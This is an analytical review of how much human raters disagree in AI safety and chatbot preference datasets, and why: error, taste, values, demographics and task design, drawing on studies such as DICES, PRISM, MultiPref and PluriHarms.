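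The chatbot data with the most ratings per item concern safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In one part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, 990 conversations each received 60 to 70 labels from raters in the United States and India.

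For each of the 350 conversations, raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the reply counted as unsafe for that rater, so one careless "yes" could change that rater's overall label. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

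These raters agreed only a little more than chance would predict. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) calculated Krippendorff's alpha for different groups of the 104 and mostly got values between 0.15 and 0.20. Given how often each label was used, two raters would agree about 47% of the time by chance, and an alpha of 0.17 corresponds to about 56% agreement. On a typical conversation, around 70% of raters in a group chose the most popular label.

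Having many raters also did not bring the crowd into agreement with experts. A trust and safety specialist labeled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. If the crowd's random errors were the only cause, the two kinds of mismatch should be closer in number. The experts seem to have applied a stricter standard, and more raters from the same crowd would not have closed the gap.

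### Differences within and between groups

Most of the disagreement in DICES was between people of the same gender or the same generation. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured agreement within and between demographic groups. Alpha was 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women, and 0.175 between men and women. The results for age groups were just as close. If disagreement came mainly from groups with opposing views, agreement should be much higher within groups than between them.

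Differences were larger when raters were grouped by both race and gender. White men agreed more with one another (alpha 0.218) than with everyone else (0.173), and they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women agreed less with one another (0.073) than with outsiders (0.134), so they had no common view as a group. To test whether chance could explain such gaps, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the figures. The result for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of groups tested, while the result for Asian women was significant only before the correction. Each group had just nine members, so neither result is strong evidence about White men or Asian women in general.

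Group differences can still be large on particular items. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. Averaging over all conversations would dilute a difference like this, because most conversations don't involve lynching.

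Homan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to both parts of DICES. With other traits held constant, race alone and gender alone had fairly weak effects, but some combinations had stronger ones. For example, the model estimates that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe.

Newer datasets have similar results. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. They rated how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were, with about 32 ratings per image. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.24. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The equivalent figure for Black and White raters, the widest gap between ethnic groups, was 0.57. These differences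 are real but small, so guesses about a person's rating based on their gender or ethnicity would often be wrong.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) also measured psychological traits. A hundred people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 and answered questionnaires about their values, moral views, empathy and familiarity with AI. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to combine. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. The figures for traits are low partly because the prompts ranged from harmless to appalling, which created a lot of variance unrelated to the raters. But the low figures also mean that the questionnaires captured only part of what makes one person's ratings differ from another's.

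The causes of the remaining differences are unclear. Aroyo and colleagues say that in DICES, too, they can't yet distinguish sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design or unclear items.

### How far this applies to preferences

Most of these datasets contain more disagreement than a random sample of items would, because their designers went looking for it.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Items | Labels per item | How designers chose the items |
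|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | Whether one sentence follows from another | 496 | 39 on average | Spread across five datasets |
| ChaosNLI, from αNLI | Which event better explains a story | 1,532 | 100 | A complete development set |
| ChaosNLI, from SNLI and MNLI | Whether a statement follows from a context | 3,113 | 100 | First five raters split 3 to 2 |
| Wang and colleagues, contentious pairs | Similarity of two sentences | 6,051 | 19 | First four raters differed widely |
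| DICES, smaller part | Safety of a chatbot's reply | 350 | 104 | Users had tried to provoke the chatbot |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Harm in AI-generated images | 1,000 | About 32 | Priority to images that split earlier raters |
| PluriHarms | Harm in prompts | 150 | 100 | Extra borderline prompts |

The first two rows are the best guide to ordinary items, and most items in both had one dominant answer. On αNLI, the votes on an item tended to be either nearly unanimous or quite evenly split.

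None of the seven has raters choose which of two chatbot responses they prefer. The αNLI task is closest in form because raters choose between two options, but they pick the more likely explanation, not the one they prefer. No public preference dataset appears to have 20 or more human labels on every item. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how the choice of raters affects rankings of AI models, describes preference datasets that keep each rater's label as "scarce". MultiPref has only four labels per item, and PRISM has one rater per conversation. Some datasets have many votes per item only because the votes come from AI models. In PersonalLLM, which *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* uses, they come from reward models.

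Four labels are too few for the tests that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, explain that methods for detecting two clusters become unstable with around five raters per item. They propose a simpler measure for small panels:

opposition = 2 × min(low share, high share) × (1 − middle share)

The low and high shares are the fractions of raters who chose the bottom and top of the scale. The measure is 1 if half the raters chose each end and 0 if either end got no raters. It can flag an item on which a few raters gave opposite answers, but it has the same sampling error as any other figure from a few labels.

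Lasting disagreement is plausibly at least as common in preference data as in inference data. People who had passed a screening test still split over some inference questions, which have something close to a correct answer, and preference items often have no correct answer. *Whose Gold?* reports that two screened experts judging the same MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. But the two responses in a preference item are often about equally good, so many raters may have no firm view. Their votes would then split evenly without any groups holding opposing views.

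A modest study could find out which of these is more common. At roughly a dollar per label, collecting 100 labels on each of 300 ordinary preference items would cost about $30,000, and asking the same people again a few weeks later would double that. The first round would measure how raters split on each item, and the second would show how many stood by their choice.

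## How much of the disagreement is error, and how much is taste or values?

Suppose 70% of raters choose response A and 30% choose B. Everyone in the pool might prefer A but pick the wrong response 30% of the time. Or 30% of the pool might prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes. The vote split is 70/30 in both cases, however many raters the developer adds.

Asking each rater the same question again later could show whether a 70–30 split between A and B comes from error or from a real difference in preference. If everyone prefers A but errs at random 30% of the time, a rater chooses A both times with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and B both times with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so only 58% of raters would repeat their answer. If 30% of raters really prefer B and nobody errs, every rater would give the same answer twice.

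Real data will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose 82% of raters repeat their answer. If every rater has the same error rate e, the chance of repeating is (1 − e)² + e², which is 82% when e is 10%. With that much error, 75% of the pool must really prefer A to produce a 70% vote for it, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. So 25% of the pool prefers B, although 30% voted for it.

Two different raters disagree on this item 42% of the time, and a rater who judges it twice contradicts herself 18% of the time. Raters' own inconsistency therefore accounts for 18/42, or 43%, of the disagreement, and stable differences between people account for the other 57%.

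Stable differences aren't always differences in taste or values, though. A rater who misunderstood the instructions will probably make the same mistake twice, and one who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent. Conversely, a rater who likes both responses equally can change her answer without having made an error either time.

### Reasons, habits and review

A rater's other labels can help distinguish error from taste. Suppose the rater who wanted the long necklace answer also chose the longer response on 9 of 10 other items where most raters preferred the shorter one. Someone choosing at random would do that only about 1% of the time, so a misclick is a poor explanation for her necklace label. She may like detail, or she may be picking the longer response without reading either.

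Written reasons can settle some of these cases, especially if the rater and her colleagues review them later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI* on 500 of the ChaosNLI inference items. Four raters labeled every item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each of their 1,933 labels. At least a month later, the same four raters judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They saw all the reasons for an item, including their own, without names.

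Raters upheld 88.6% of their own labels. One item paired a sentence saying that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with another saying that inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". She later rejected this reason, since a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one, but two of the other three raters accepted it.

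Removing the labels that raters withdrew raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. An average of 1 would mean that every item had a single label, so roughly a third of the surplus labels were errors by the raters' own later judgment. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only labels that at least two of the other three raters accepted, alpha rose to 0.69 and the average fell to 1.28. This test is stricter because it also removes labels that a rater stood by after reflection but most of the other raters did not accept.

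The self-review may also overstate how much of the disagreement is error. Raters read everyone else's reasons before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded by a good argument for another label, and others may have rejected a badly worded reason for a label they still believed in.

Chew and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that the labels raters withdrew often matched the consensus. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. That comparison is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the labels. But raters were also less likely to reject their own labels on those items. A developer who treats every minority label as an error would therefore discard many that the raters would stand by.

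The previous studies with 100 labels per item did not show whether lasting splits came from people who were all unsure. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let raters choose more than one label, and 83% of responses had only one. Most of the variation came from people who gave different clear answers. Some of them may still have been unsure and picked only the likeliest label, even though they could have chosen more than one.

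### What split preferences are about

These review studies concern inference, where a label can be plainly wrong. For preferences between chatbot responses, the main evidence on the causes of disagreement is still *Diverging Preferences*. In the version published in 2025, diverging items made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of these items from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of the authors then independently coded 50 more from each dataset to test the categories.

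| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes or invented facts in a response | 14% | 24% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| A refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
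| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because an item can have several causes. For example, two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" might differ in both length and the quality of the verse. Length and format are much more common causes than moral questions, and no split in the HelpSteer2 sample involved a refusal on safety grounds.

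Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of them. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to. Its "mistakes" row covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters missed or didn't mind. It has no row for mistakes by raters, and adding one would be difficult because someone reading two responses can't tell whether a rater misclicked. If one necklace answer is seven times as long as the other, a coder will reasonably attribute the disagreement to length, even if the fourth rater pressed the wrong button.

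Zhang and colleagues also coded only items on which raters had disagreed. Many pairs on which raters agree presumably differ in length and format too. To show that length causes disagreement, researchers would need to find that large differences in length are more common when raters disagree than when they agree.

Even trained readers can easily misjudge why other people disagree. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, read inference items that raters had labeled differently and sorted them into ten categories. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) applied the same categories using reasons that raters had written while labeling. Agreement between the two sets of codes was low, with an alpha of only 0.30. Zhang and colleagues' coders agreed better, with alphas of 0.68 and 0.62, but they were all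 working without the raters' own reasons. The samples are also small, and a figure of 14% from 50 to 100 items has a margin of error of about 7 to 10 points.

Error could still be the main cause of the 39%. If everyone in the pool really agreed about every MultiPref item, but each rater picked the wrong response 10% of the time, at least one of the four raters would still differ from the others on 34% of items. The comparison is rough, because it ignores ties and Zhang and colleagues left out items with only slight preferences. Even so, the number of split items isn't enough to tell whether raters really disagree, so how often raters contradict themselves matters a great deal.

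### How often people repeat a choice

Researchers seldom measure how much of the disagreement is error and how much is taste or values. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work on language data and found that studies rarely report how well raters agree with their own earlier labels.

One recent exception, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), used pairs of chatbot responses to study whether people like answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

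| First choice | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

About a quarter of these raters' strong preferences changed within three days, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and should have known what they wanted. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use and tested their model only on the strong ones.

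The sample is very small, so the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 87% for strong preferences and from 41% to 77% for slight ones. The gap between the two may be due to chance. A rater who moved to "about the same" also counted as not repeating her choice, although she hadn't reversed it.

If every failure to repeat a judgment had been a reversal, a 68% repeat rate would imply a 20% error rate. Four raters with that error rate would produce at least one dissenter on 59% of items even if they all wanted the same thing, well above the 39% in MultiPref. Instability on this scale could therefore account for all of MultiPref's split items. It probably doesn't, because some of the failures were presumably moves to a tie and because MultiPref's raters judged different material. But the possibility makes it much harder to accept, from hand-coding alone, that most disagreement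 isn't error.

Other judgments of taste are steadier. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two people label examples, partly by whether they found them annoying. Each rater unknowingly labeled 80 examples twice. One kept her label 61 times and the other 67 times. Only seven of the first rater's 19 changes and two of the second's 13 moved an example into or out of "annoying", so each rater was consistent about what annoyed them more than 90% of the time.

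### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many unstable labels don't reflect any preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes. A related idea is the constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference is a real reaction, but a slightly different question might have produced another one.

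Ghafouri and colleagues found cases in chatbot data where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where the pairs were less alike, 36% did. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to a reworded version.

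Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent PRISM ratings of exactly repeated material. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences and 9% signs of confusion about the task. The one remaining case was a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these ratings for being inconsistent, so the 57% figure doesn't apply to PRISM labels as a whole. The classification also depends partly on the material being rated. They define a non-attitude as an unstable response to something that gives no basis for a preference, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting almost has to count as one.

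Scores on a 100-point scale may also be less stable than choices. Someone who gives a greeting 50 one day and 80 the next could still prefer it to a rude reply on both days.

A defender of standard practice can accept all of this and reply that unstable answers still contain information. If a person picks A 75% of the time, she has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn that from enough labels. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right for constructed preferences. They object to averaging non-attitudes, or answers that depend on the wording or order of the options, because the result reflects the questionnaire more than the people.

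Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving less weight to inconsistent raters. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases results towards leniency. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link could come from the scale. If so, filtering would remove people with a more permissive view of harm while making the data look cleaner.

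Weak preferences are probably common when both responses are good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged them. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence can reasonably be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

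The participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced a figure of about 81%, so the observed 79% mostly reflects how easily people were satisfied. This still matters for preference data, because if a form had made these people choose one response, many of their votes would have been between two answers they were happy with.

### The form of the question

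Some disagreement comes from how researchers ask for judgments. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from a dataset released by Anthropic. Each item went to two students, who each judged it twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they saw both responses and chose one or neither.

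The format made little difference to how often the two students agreed. They gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) on 54% of items when Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred preferences from the students' separate ratings of the responses, and on 59% when they compared the responses directly. A student gave the same answer in both formats only 60% of the time, about as often as the two students agreed with each other within one format.

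Opposite choices are more informative, because they exclude cases where someone had no preference. Two students chose opposite responses on 14% of items in the rating format and 19% in the comparison format. When one student judged the same item in both formats, the two choices were opposite 12% of the time. If we treat that 12% as the rate at which people contradict themselves, stable differences between people account for only about 14% to 37% of the opposite choices between students. The true share is probably higher, since people should switch more when the format changes than when they are asked again in the same format.

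Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that few items were contentious in both formats. The overlap between the two sets of contentious items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. This may go too far, because with two raters per item, a divisive item will often get two matching labels by chance and drop out of one set. The instructions to the students were also deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, to encourage personal interpretations, so a stricter task might have shown less switching.

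A poorly defined question can divide even a large panel. Jiang and de Marneffe found inference items in which both sentences were questions. A question is neither true nor false, so the instructions gave raters no way to decide whether one question contradicts another. One item paired "Where is art?" with "What is the place of virtue?" Of a hundred raters, 59 chose "neither", 40 chose "definitely incorrect", and one chose "definitely correct". Another hundred might well split the same way, but it would be odd to call this a clash of values.

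Clearer questions and shared training seem to reduce disagreement. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two raters agreed in 99.25% of 400 situations on whether a remembered preference applied. They agreed less on which replies were acceptable. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters all agreed on 62% of items when judging whether stigma was present. In the next round, a newcomer joined two experienced raters, and all three agreed on only 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, and the other two found it in 30% and 25%.

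Neither study tested the same people on the same items with better and worse instructions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and small pilot studies to find out whether disagreements come from the instructions, but also warn against rules so rigid that raters stop using their own judgment. If the instructions told raters always to choose the shorter response, nearly all disagreement over length would disappear from MultiPref's labels, even though the raters who like detail would still prefer it.

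### How much is left for taste and values

Nobody has directly measured how much of the disagreement is error, because no large preference dataset combines several raters per item with written reasons and repeat labels from the same raters. The available figures give only a wide range.

Zhang and colleagues' 75% is best read as an upper bound, because it counts items where a difference in taste could explain the split, whether or not it did, and includes unclear prompts that raters may have read differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev's data suggest that at least 14% to 37% of opposing choices reflect lasting differences between people, though some of those could be lasting misunderstandings. In *VariErr NLI*, raters upheld about 66% of their own surplus labels on review, and their colleagues upheld about 38%, but those labels were about inference rather than preferences.

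A reasonable guess is that between a third and a half of the disagreement in ordinary preference data reflects differences in values, including taste, though the evidence doesn't rule out a fifth or three quarters. Much of the rest probably comes from weak preferences between two acceptable responses, which can change from day to day, rather than from carelessness.

Much less of the disagreement is about what a model should do. Safety refusals played a role in 16% of the split MultiPref items that Zhang and colleagues coded, or about 6% of the whole dataset, and in none of the split HelpSteer2 items they coded. These shares depend heavily on what users asked. Most prompts in these datasets are everyday requests, and a dataset with more questions about politics, religion or dangerous activities would probably divide raters over values more often.

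## Does a larger or more varied pool bring in different judgments?

Hiring more people from the same source makes a pool bigger without changing its mix of views. If one crowdworker in 200 holds some unusual view about how chatbots should answer, a pool of 20 has a 90% chance of including nobody who holds it, while a pool of 2,000 will include about ten people who do. But if only four people judge each item, at least one of those ten will judge only about 2% of items, so the labels will barely show their view.

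Recruiting raters from a different source can change the vote split. Suppose 75% of crowdworkers prefer the short necklace answer but only 45% of jewellers do. A pool with equal numbers of each splits 60/40, and the chance that two random raters disagree rises from 37.5% to 48%. How often this happens depends on how differently the two groups judge the same items, and few datasets can be used to measure that.

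### Crowdworkers and experts

MultiPref is one of the few datasets that allow this comparison, because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each item. *Whose Gold?*, by the independent researcher Anik Jha, compares the two groups' verdicts. When the two people in a group disagree, the group has no majority, so the share of items on which the groups seem to pick opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for resolving these splits. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 items where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups gave different labels (A, B or a tie) on 23.6% of these items and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 such items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

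These figures are weaker evidence that experts judge differently than they seem, because two pairs of raters from a single pool would also disagree sometimes. If 82% of all raters, expert or not, preferred the same response on every item, two unanimous pairs would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. A better test is whether a crowdworker and an expert disagree more often than two crowdworkers or two experts do. The experts on a MultiPref item disagreed with each other about half the time, so the rate of disagreement between crowdworkers and experts may not be able to go much higher.

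Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by how often their responses won, and crowd and expert labels produced the same order. A win rate is an average over many comparisons, so disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model appears in 1,000 comparisons and the two groups pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If the crowd favours the model in 46 of those and the experts favour it in the other 46, its two win rates are the same. If the split is 56 to 36, they differ by two percentage points.

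The actual differences were about that size, ranging from 2.1 points lower with crowd labels to 2.8 points higher. With roughly 3,500 comparisons per model, chance would typically produce a difference of about one point. The two groups therefore probably do favour slightly different models, and these differences are better evidence of a real difference between the groups than the 9.2% is.

Shifts of this size can reorder models that are close together. Jha estimates that if ten models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping when the rater pool changed. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps, changing the ranking, is about 86% (roughly 1 − 0.8⁹). With 20 models, a change would be almost certain.

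The 0.86 is a rough figure. Jha trusts the method because it gives a 28% chance of a change for six evenly spaced models, the same rate that resampling the real data gave. That match is partly luck, because the real models weren't evenly spaced. Two were only 0.8 points apart, and the method gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. The study is also small, has one author, and ranks only six models in each of its two datasets.

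A reward model learns from individual rows, so a stable ranking does not guarantee consistent training data. If the two groups really prefer different responses on some items, those rows will differ even when the averages agree.

### Recruiting across countries

In the best-known attempt to widen the pool, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. About 300 came from the United Kingdom and another 300 from the United States, and each of these groups roughly matched its country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants wrote their own opening messages, often about their values or something controversial, and scored responses from up to four models. But they all spoke English, and the sample leaned White, Western and educated.

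PRISM can't show how a varied pool splits on an item, because only one person took part in each conversation. Its closest equivalent to shared items is clusters of almost identical messages. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that preferences differed between people within such clusters, but people who asked the same question could have received different responses, which might explain some of the differences.

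PRISM can show how the ranking of its 21 models depends on who is in the sample. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the regional groups are small and Kirk and colleagues found that the scores were very noisy even in random samples of 100 people.

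They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly, and all-male groups made worse choices for the US population than mixed groups did. A group of 100 White Americans appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative group did, but worse for people who weren't White, which an average over everyone would not have shown.

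In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four on offer. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice, so people's tastes overlapped, but whichever model was chosen, more than half would have preferred another.

A much larger pool makes the group differences easier to see. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. They work for Prolific, which supplies research participants and so has an interest in showing that recruitment matters. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over, while in the UK it came second and tenth in the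 same age groups.

A very small change in preferences can move a model a few places, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Participants also chose their own topics, so if younger people asked for different kinds of help, a model could rank higher among them even if younger and older people would have agreed about every response.

### When nobody offers the preferred answer

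A rater can only choose between the responses on the screen. When telling a chatbot about a bereavement, some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If both replies are secular, religious raters will have to choose on some other basis, such as length, and their votes won't show whether they would have preferred a religious reply.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to test how common this problem is. The prompts were everyday requests for things like travel tips or help with writing, and each came with four responses. One was a standard response from a Llama model. The researchers chose the other three to include two opposing values and a balance between them. One set of prompts contrasted traditional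 values, such as religion, with secular ones, and another contrasted security with self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within every country, though the most common position was near the middle. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 21 models and had an AI judge place the responses on the same scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41% of the human scores. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time and one that emphasized security 30% of the time.

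The responses in the survey were designed to bring out differences in values, so ordinary items would show less variation. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues also showed that the missing options matter for training. To simulate a rater who always favours the same value, such as tradition, they had an AI judge choose whichever of PRISM's responses to each prompt was closer to that value. Models trained on those choices barely moved towards the value, even though the responses came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", training usually worked well, and the trained model's responses were closer to the target value than the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time.

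They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Its 3,603 raters come from the same five countries but are separate from the 15,000 survey participants. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how a varied pool disagrees on the same item. That disagreement depends on the candidate responses as well as the raters. The same people would probably disagree less about values if they chose between four ordinary responses from one model.

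### How much demographic traits explain

Differences between groups can be easy to detect and still account for little of the disagreement. Suppose the pool is half women and half men, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men prefer response A. A survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly detect that 20-point gap, but gender explains only 4% of the variance in the votes. Two women disagree 48% of the time, and a woman and a man disagree 52% of the time, so most of the disagreement would remain if the developer hired only women.

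In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that 10 of 13 demographic and psychological measures were statistically significant predictors of harm ratings, but together they explained 2.3% of the variance. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race had no significant effect on its own, although it slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

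The wide range of prompts in PluriHarms keeps that 2.3% low, so a fairer test is how much a rater's traits help predict her label when the item is known. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual labels in five datasets, on qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and the safety of chatbot replies. Its predictions improved somewhat when it was given the raters' age, gender, race and education, and much more when it was given only each rater's ID number, which let it learn her habits from her other labels.

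The four traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone for people whose labels the model had never seen. The earlier gain came mainly from raters whose unusual combination of traits let the model identify them individually. If the data include only one Asian man in his sixties without a degree, a model can learn how he labels without learning anything about Asian men in general.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, that raters differ in patterned ways, but mostly not along demographic lines. They measured how much different kinds of information about new raters reduced the error in predicting their labels. A handful of a rater's past labels helped significantly in all four of their large datasets. Demographic traits usually helped little, except in a survey of Americans' political opinions, where party affiliation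 was very informative. When a language model summarized each rater's values from those past labels, the summaries kept at least 70% of the useful information. On the DICES safety data, sorting raters into two groups by these summaries kept 60% of it.

Apparent group effects can also come from a few unusual individuals. If three strict women each label hundreds of tweets, an analysis that treats every label as coming from a different person may find that women are stricter. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that gender no longer had a significant effect on how raters labelled tweets once the analysis allowed for differences between individual raters and between tweets. *Who and What?* (2026) ran the same analysis on two halves of the raters in D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from many countries. The only rater characteristic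 with a reliable effect of its own in both halves was a moral attitude, concern for care, rather than a demographic trait. About 40% of the effects that were reliable in both halves were combinations of a rater characteristic with a feature of the text.

Of these studies, only Sorensen and colleagues' covers preferences, and only in part. Its PRISM results were too noisy to support firm conclusions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM in more detail in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and found that people differed consistently in how much they rewarded certain features, especially length. But using personal information, such as someone's stated priorities or ratings in other conversations, improved predictions of which response that person would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. With about six conversations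 per person, there was too little data to estimate individual tastes well, so the small gain doesn't mean that tastes are nearly the same.

Demographic variety is still worth having. A trait that explains little on average can matter a great deal on particular items, as with the DICES conversation about lynching, and a developer can't find such items if nobody from the affected group is in the pool. But a pool that matches the census by age, gender and race can still lack important views. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* recommends looking for the factors that divide people on the task at hand. For hate speech, people's social media use and their opinions about online toxicity greatly help predict their labels. For the necklace item, it might be useful to ask raters whether they like detailed answers.

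### AI models as raters

A panel of AI models from different companies can look varied, but the 32 models that Li, Yu and Li tested were worth fewer than four human labels per item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit with nine models from seven families on the ChaosNLI inference items. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority, and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

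effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

where k is the number of models and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Five models already provide about 2.0, and even an unlimited number would provide no more than 2.6. On a set of preference items with known correct answers, the nine models were again worth about two votes. For comparison, ten human labels on the inference items were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

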